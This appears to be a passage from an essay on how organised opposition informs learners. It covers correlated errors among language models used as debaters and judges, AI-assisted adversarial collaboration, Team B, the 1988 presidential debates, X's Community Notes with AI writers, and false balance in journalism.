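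Using two different models should make the opponents more independent, though probably less than one might expect. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured errors on estimation problems such as "how many piano tuners are there?" A correlation of 1 means that two sets of errors rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two different models.

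### Different models, same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models. For one set of 71 models, each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time by chance, but they agreed 60% of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. A learner would have gained almost no variety by consulting both.

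More accurate models also shared more of their errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. They had to correct for the fact that accurate models agree often simply because both are right. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, will be both right or both wrong on

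0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions

If they actually match on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%. Goel and colleagues refined this measure so that two different wrong answers count as a disagreement.

They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. A large model from the Chinese company Alibaba marked a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a larger, more accurate model from Meta as 67% correct. An AI judge may therefore miss the errors it shares with a debater.

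The leading models of 2026 show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

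Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation. If the student gets the same verdict from all three models, that an objection fails, her evidence is equivalent to fewer than one and a half independent opinions.

People seem to be more varied than AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), Claude and Gemini made almost unrelated errors across 62 tasks, with a correlation of 0.12, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. The similarity between two models evidently depends a lot on which models they are and on the task.

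The figures may also exaggerate the problem a little. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions that all or nearly all of 37 models answered wrongly, and found that the models sometimes agreed because the test was flawed. Some wrong options are so tempting that independent people would choose them too.

Only one opponent has to raise an objection for a learner to hear it, so how often all the opponents miss the same thing may matter more than how much two of them overlap on average. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured this for 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or about 5%, compared with an estimate of about 2% based on the overlap between pairs of models. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but no vote among those models could have produced the right answer to any of them.

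On other questions, at least one model has the right answer. This was true of 98.4% of the questions put to 15 models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The vote did worse than the best single model because models that were wrong tended to pick the same wrong option. When only one model is right, a vote discards its answer, but a debate at least gives it a chance to present its reasoning.

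Carro and colleagues had AI judges discuss a question in panels. In panels without much diversity, outnumbered judges who were right gave up their answers more often than outnumbered judges who were wrong corrected theirs. In diverse panels, the reverse was true. A lone dissenter seems more likely to succeed when the others do not all share the same mistake.

### When AI organises the dispute

Researchers have also begun to use AI to set up adversarial collaborations. Barbara Mellers, who was the arbiter in the Linda dispute, led a recent example, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026). People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and the study brought together two camps who disagreed about whether people overestimate it even more when the group is also a minority in their own community.

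Language models extracted each camp's claims, organised them to show where the camps disagreed, and drafted experiments. The human researchers turned the drafts into two preregistered experiments, which varied both the ethnicity of the minority faces and the ethnic make-up of participants' communities. Overestimation was greater when the group was a minority both among the faces and in the participant's community. After seeing the results, the two camps moved closer in their confidence in the main hypotheses, which Hertwig and Kahneman never quite did. Nobody ran the same collaboration without AI, so how much the models contributed is unknown.

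An organiser of this kind has some of a curator's power. It determines which sentences in a camp's papers count as claims and which disagreement is central. If it leaves out a claim, the experiment may never test that claim. Mellers and colleagues suggest that an AI can serve as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. That could persuade reluctant camps to take part, but people may also be slower to question what an organiser leaves out if both sides consider it neutral.

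In this case, the scientists whose claims the models summarised could correct the summaries. A learner who asks a chatbot to set out both sides of the argument about meat doesn't have that protection, because no farmer or campaigner checks the summary before she reads it.

In *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish, 2026), AI agents played rival theorists who disagreed about how people sort things into categories. One theory holds that people compare a new item with remembered examples, another that they group similar items into clusters, and a third that they learn a rule and memorise the exceptions.

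A language model wrote computer programs to represent each theory. The agents proposed experiments on which the theories disagreed, and the system ran the one it predicted would be most informative. It then updated its confidence in each theory, and the agents criticised their rivals and revised their own models. The experiments were simulated. The researchers generated the "human" data from one of the three theories, so they knew which theory the system should favour.

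The true theory always won when none of the simulated answers were random. When the researchers made some of them random, the theory of remembered examples still won whenever it was true, and so did the cluster theory, except at the highest noise level. But the system could no longer identify the rule theory once more than 10% of the answers were random. The researchers suspect that the component that wrote the programs was better at writing them for the other two theories.

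Every theory had an advocate who could propose experiments, but the rule theory still lost disputes in which it was true. Nobody had designed the system to disfavour it. The researchers could see the problem because they had chosen the right answer themselves, but in a real dispute the theory would have seemed to lose fairly.

An organiser can also affect the outcome by choosing the order of speakers. In some debates in the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, the second speaker could see the first speaker's latest argument before replying. The second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates in five of the six pairings of models, probably because it had the last word.

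Camps can take back some of this control. Each could approve the summary of its own claims before anyone designs a test, as the human protocols already require. Chandramouli and colleagues' system also accepts programs written by hand, so supporters of the rule theory could supply their own. Two camps that trusted different AI systems could have each system list the disagreements, then look closely at any that appeared on only one list.

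### What could make opponents more independent

The easiest change is to use models from different developers, but the evidence that this helps is rather weak. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors slightly more often than others did, by 2 percentage points in one set of questions and 7 in another. Chen found a similarly small difference. Hossain and colleagues found hardly any:

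| Pair of models judging responses | Correlation of errors |
|---|---|
| Two of Google's Gemini models | 0.40 |
| Two leading models from different companies | 0.42 |
| A leading model and a small model that anyone can download | 0.07 |

The last row suggests that a difference in ability does more than a difference in brand. If one model is wrong on a share p of questions and the other on a share q, both are wrong on

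pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The leading models were wrong about 11% of the time and the small ones about 34%. Two leading models from different companies would both be wrong on about 5.3% of questions, and a leading model and a small one on about 4.8%. The small model makes about three times as many mistakes but is no worse as a second opinion, because its mistakes overlap less with the leading model's. It would also raise more false objections, which the judge would have to sort out. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic who knows no more than the judge is often little use.

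Different training data might help more, but none of these studies tested this by training capable models on separate collections of text. Hossain and colleagues tested whether later training makes models' errors more alike by giving three small models extra training based on rewards, and the models' errors became slightly less alike. However, Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, so the cause remains uncertain.

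The human experiments give some reason to prefer opponents who really hold different values. The four models that Carro and colleagues tested in 2025 came from three companies, but they consistently put obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise when the two conflicted. A designer can tell one of them to argue the other way, and it may do so very well, but it is less clear that it would find the considerations that someone who really cared more about promises would notice. Developers could train models on different moral outlooks and compare the objections they raise, which would test their independence more directly than counting shared errors on questions with known answers.

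The studies of shared errors did not examine who paid for the models. Dewatripont and Tirole's theoretical work on paid partisans supports having a separate funder for each side, but separately funded advisers may still have the same knowledge. For example, a vegetarian campaign and a farmers' association could each pay for an adviser to defeat the other and unknowingly license the same model.

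## Institutions in which organised opposition failed

Two opponents who know different things and believe what they say can still leave a learner badly informed. Somebody has to decide who the opponents are, which points they may raise and how much space each gets. Institutions have made these decisions in several ways, and some of the results are well documented.

### A rival panel with a known view

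In the 1970s, the US intelligence agencies wrote a yearly National Intelligence Estimate of the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces for the president. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, thought these estimates understated Soviet progress. In August 1975 its chairman proposed a "competitive analysis", in which outsiders would study the same secret data and see whether it supported different conclusions. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, suggested that the board first examine an estimate already under way. The board did so, found weaknesses and asked again in April 1976. George Bush, who had replaced Colby by then, agreed. The Los Angeles Times (1993) described the exercise as a concession to the right wing of President Ford's party in an election year.

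The outsiders, who became known as Team B, worked in three panels. One studied Soviet air defences, another studied Soviet missile accuracy, and the third, led by Richard Pipes, a Soviet specialist at Harvard, studied Soviet objectives. Members of the advisory board helped choose all three panels, so people who already thought the estimates too mild helped select those who would test the estimates.

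Pipes's panel concluded that the Soviet Union meant to surpass the United States in strategic arms and was on its way to doing so. It argued that Soviet leaders were building forces to fight and win a nuclear war. It said American analysts had missed this because they judged those forces by the American doctrine of mutual assured destruction, which holds that neither side can win a nuclear war because each can destroy the other.

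In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence approved of outside review in principle. But it found that the panel on objectives represented "only one segment of the spectrum of opinion", and that the choice of members had predetermined the outcome. The panel also spent much of its time criticising old estimates, although the advisory board and the director of central intelligence had agreed it would produce alternatives to parts of the new one. The agencies made things worse by sending fairly junior analysts to argue with famous outsiders.

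If the committee was right, the panel would have issued its warning whether or not the Soviet Union was seeking superiority, so a president could learn nothing about Soviet intentions from the warning alone. He could still learn from the panel's arguments, since other people could check them, and the committee thought some of the panel's technical criticisms were valid. The two technical panels did better, with real give and take. The advisory board had helped to choose those panels too, so a biased choice of opponents may do less damage where data can correct them.

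Two senators on the committee defended the exercise. Daniel Patrick Moynihan thought it reasonable to pick people who disagreed with the estimates, since the purpose was to find out why the estimates had been misleading. He added that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call the panel biased. Malcolm Wallop pointed out that the agencies had confined their own dissenters to "little footnotes". He also objected that the committee had refused to judge whose estimates were correct, and said nobody can assess the quality of opposing arguments without doing so.

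Accuracy matters most, as Wallop said, but a president reading both documents in 1976 could not check Soviet intentions, so he had to rely partly on how each side had reached its view. Moynihan's defence would be stronger if the official estimate had argued the opposite case, but according to the committee, the agencies held a wide range of views and the exercise wrongly cast them as doves. Suppose we score views of the Soviet threat from 0 to 10, with the agencies averaging 5 and the panel at 9. A reader who splits the difference ends up at 7. Nobody appointed a further panel at 1, which would have brought him back to 5.

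Senator Gary Hart went further than his colleagues and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to force a bleaker estimate. Later opinion is similarly divided. Powerbase's *Team B* quotes the Cold War historian Raymond Garthoff, who thought it unsurprising that a panel with ominous assumptions reached ominous findings. A critic quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* complained that every member of the panel had made a career of viewing the Soviet threat with alarm. But the introduction to the panel's report in NIPP's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the analytical mistakes the panel identified still weaken American intelligence.

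Pipes and his colleagues believed what they argued and had full access to the evidence, so they were the earnest opponents Mill wanted, but only one camp had chosen them.

### Two rivals who agree on the questions

In 1976 the League of Women Voters, a non-partisan civic group, revived debates between American presidential candidates after sixteen years without any. In 1987 the Republican and Democratic parties moved to take over the debates by announcing a Commission on Presidential Debates. The League objected that party control would deprive voters of one of their few chances to see the candidates outside carefully managed events. The commission still chose the League to sponsor the last debate of 1988, between George Bush and Michael Dukakis.

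Two weeks before that debate, the campaigns gave the League a 16-page agreement that they had negotiated in private and would not change. According to the League of Women Voters' *League Refuses to "Help Perpetrate a Fraud"* (1988), the campaigns demanded control over the choice of questioners, the make-up of the audience and press access to the hall. Nancy Neuman, the League's president, added in *Statement by Nancy M. Neuman President, League of Women Voters* that the campaigns had insisted on reviewing the moderator's opening comments before an earlier debate. The League withdrew on 3 October. The commission quickly took over at the candidates' request, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Bipartisan Group to Sponsor L.A. Debate* (1988).

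An agreement between two rivals can be fair to both and still protect them from scrutiny by everyone else. Bush and Dukakis were real opponents, and each could be trusted to resist any rule that favoured the other. But neither wanted a question that would embarrass them both, such as one about a failed policy that both parties had supported. On such questions they shared an interest, like the two campaign groups in the formal model that both wanted more authority over school lessons.

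The commission also decided which other candidates could take part. From 2000 it required them to average at least 15% in five national polls and to appear on enough state ballots to win the election in principle. This is hard for a new party, because its candidate needs publicity to reach 15% and the debates are among the best publicity available. If a challenger with 10% support had the strongest objection to a policy that both main parties share, most viewers would never hear it.

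The League's account is not neutral, because it was losing its own role. Its evidence is also stronger on who controlled the event than on what voters missed, since nobody ran the same debate with independent questioners. But the campaigns' terms covered exactly the choices that someone deciding which objections people hear would want to make.

The best defence of the commission is that no one can force a candidate to attend. A sponsor who refuses the candidates' terms may get no debate. Voters had once gone sixteen years without one, whereas the commission held debates at every presidential election for three decades. The commission also needed a rule on who could take part. If twenty candidates shared ninety minutes, each would have four and a half minutes, and viewers would learn little about any of them. These constraints justify an entry threshold and some bargaining over staging, but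 they do much less to justify letting the candidates choose who questions them.

### Notes that need support from both camps

The social media platform X lets almost anyone raise an objection. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta, TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems.

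The scoring software works out who usually disagrees from the ratings alone. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, set out the basic model, which counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It predicts the rating that a person u will give a note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a constant for the whole system and i_u measures how generous the rater is. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a roughly left-right political scale. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides, so it accounts for the support that a note gets from its own camp. The remaining term, i_n, measures how helpful people find the note regardless of camp, and X's decision depends on it.

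In a simplified example, μ is 0.5, every rater is equally generous, and nine out of ten raters are at +1, with the rest at −1.

| | Rating from people at +1 | Rating from people at −1 | Average rating | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Note B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.3 |

Note A would win a simple vote because the larger camp loves it, but note B gets the higher score. The formula stops a majority from promoting its own notes, but it doesn't measure whether a note is true. Note A might be a correct objection to a claim that people at −1 like, and their low ratings would keep it off the site.

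X shows only about a tenth of Community Notes. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 10.0% of notes up to July 2024 were shown, and that 30% of those later disappeared when their status changed. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, gives rates of 8.9% for notes by people and 18.0% for notes by AI, or about 9.6% overall. The median time from writing a note to a verdict was about six hours for both, but that excludes the wait for someone to write the note. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 10.4 hours before anyone wrote a note and another 7.2 before a verdict, by which time many people will have seen the post.

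Most of the missing notes never received enough ratings, so the low share does not prove that camps are blocking good objections. However, the R Street Institute describes a filter that holds back notes whose support comes mainly from one side, even if dozens of people have rated them and most found them helpful. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the more polarising a post is, the less likely it seems to get a note that both sides accept.

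Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings and found that raters divide along a second line as well as between left and right. They interpret this line as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement along the second line, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. If two conservatives who disagree about whether to trust health agencies both endorsed a note, the present system would not count this as agreement between opponents. Some of the unpublished notes may have been poor, though. The researchers did not check which were true, and they leave open whether X should publish them.

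A missing note may also mislead people. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues in which putting warnings on some false headlines made the false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Readers used to seeing notes might similarly assume that a post without one has passed a check, even when volunteers wrote a good correction but failed to agree on it.

The notes that do appear on X are usually good. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, and another in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. If X published notes that only one camp liked, each camp would cover the other's posts with notes, and readers would probably stop trusting any of them.

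### AI writers and the raters they have to please

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes, though human volunteers still rate the notes. Miller and colleagues report that a year later, 86% more notes were reaching readers each day. The largest AI writer, which X's own team built, produced 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of the notes X showed to readers. Among posts with a published note, 42% had notes only from AI, so much of the AI writers' work adds to what volunteers do.

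AI notes also seem to appeal across camps. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 by people on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all preferred the AI notes on average, though the difference was smallest on the right. But X showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. The AI usually could not write a note until enough users had flagged the post, so its notes arrived later and gathered fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

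The rule still applies to AI notes, and AI writers have a strong incentive to anticipate it. X limits how many notes each writer may submit based on its hit rate, which is the number of accepted notes minus the number rejected, divided by the total. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. Suppose raters accept 20 of a writer's 100 notes and reject none. The writer then submits 100 correct notes on divisive claims, and raters accept five and leave the rest undecided. Submitting them lowers its hit rate from 20% to 12.5%, so it loses the maximum allowance.

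X's writer goes further by learning from notes that people have found helpful, discarding drafts that seem unlikely to pass, and deleting some notes after as few as three ratings. In the largest stream of posts it examined in June 2026, it drafted notes on 76,787 posts and submitted them on 8,981. Much of this filtering removes poor sources and unnecessary notes, which saves volunteers a lot of time. But it can also remove a sound objection because one camp would dislike it, and then no volunteer sees it. Indicator criticises the concentration of this power among the few people who run the bots.

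### One speaker from each side

Journalists often follow a much simpler rule: they quote somebody from each side, so an objection needs only one willing expert to be reported. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) tested the effect of this rule when experts are not evenly divided.

Koehler recruited 402 Americans online and showed each person one of four statements about economics, with the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, were uncertain or disagreed. The economists largely agreed on two of the statements. For instance, 93% thought a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. They were divided on the other two. Some participants also read a short comment from one economist on each side, and Koehler told them how he had picked the comments.

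People who read two opposing comments saw less agreement among the economists on statements where agreement was high, but the comments made little difference on the divided ones. Readers were also less likely to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments had these effects even though all the readers could see the exact percentages. Support for using the economists' view to guide policy averaged 3.25 out of 5 when the agreeing comment came first, and 2.87 when the objection came first.

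Koehler had found a similar effect in three experiments with films. Participants saw how many critics had liked or disliked each of ten unnamed films and guessed its overall score out of 100. Some also read a line from the best review and one from the worst. In the experiment where these readers had to rate each excerpt, they guessed an average of 84.0 for good films, while people who saw no excerpts guessed 88.9. Both groups guessed about 54 for mediocre films.

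These effects are fairly small, and Koehler chose topics on which few people have strong feelings. He also mainly asked people what they thought the experts believed. His results are therefore compatible with the experiments in which people judged claims more accurately after hearing two AI advisers debate. A listener could follow the arguments better and still misjudge how many experts are on each side.

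An interest group can exploit the rule by finding one expert who will contradict the rest, and it has the most to gain when the facts are clearly against it. But the case for balance is serious. The minority is sometimes right, and a journalist who leaves out every unpopular view is deciding which views the audience hears. Koehler himself suggests that balance may be more important than ever now that people can choose news that suits them.

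A better rule might be to quote the dissenter and say how few experts agree with him. Northwestern University reports a later study in which stating the scientific consensus on climate change reduced the weight people gave to those who denied it. Koehler's participants saw precise figures and were still misled, so the rule probably reduces the problem without removing it. It also works only where expert opinion is good evidence. The student could learn from a survey how many philosophers oppose eating meat, but she could reasonably doubt that this settles how much attention each side deserves.

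### Who could admit an objection

| Case | Who had the power to admit an objection | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Team B | The advisory board and the director of central intelligence, who chose the panel | No outside panel to argue that the estimates were already too alarming |
| Presidential debates | The two campaigns, and the commission their parties had founded | Few objections that would hurt both parties |
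| Community Notes | Raters from both camps, since each can block a note by withholding support | Correct objections go unpublished when one camp dislikes them |
| False balance | A journalist, who needs only one expert to speak for a side | A marginal objection looks as well supported as the view it attacks |

Community Notes and balanced reporting make opposite mistakes. Suppose half of all objections are correct and two camps judge each one independently. The camp that an objection embarrasses accepts it 30% of the time if it is correct and 5% of the time if it is false. The camp that likes the objection accepts it 90% of the time if it is correct and 50% of the time if it is false.

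| Rule | Correct objections admitted | False objections admitted | Share of admitted objections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both camps must accept | 27% | 2.5% | 92% |
| Either camp is enough | 93% | 52.5% | 64% |

A learner who hears only the objections both camps accept can trust most of them, but she misses nearly three-quarters of the correct ones. If acceptance by either camp is enough, she hears almost all the correct objections and half of the false ones, and has to tell them apart herself. Neither rule would have fixed Team B or the 1988 debates, because the people most likely to raise the missing objections were not included.
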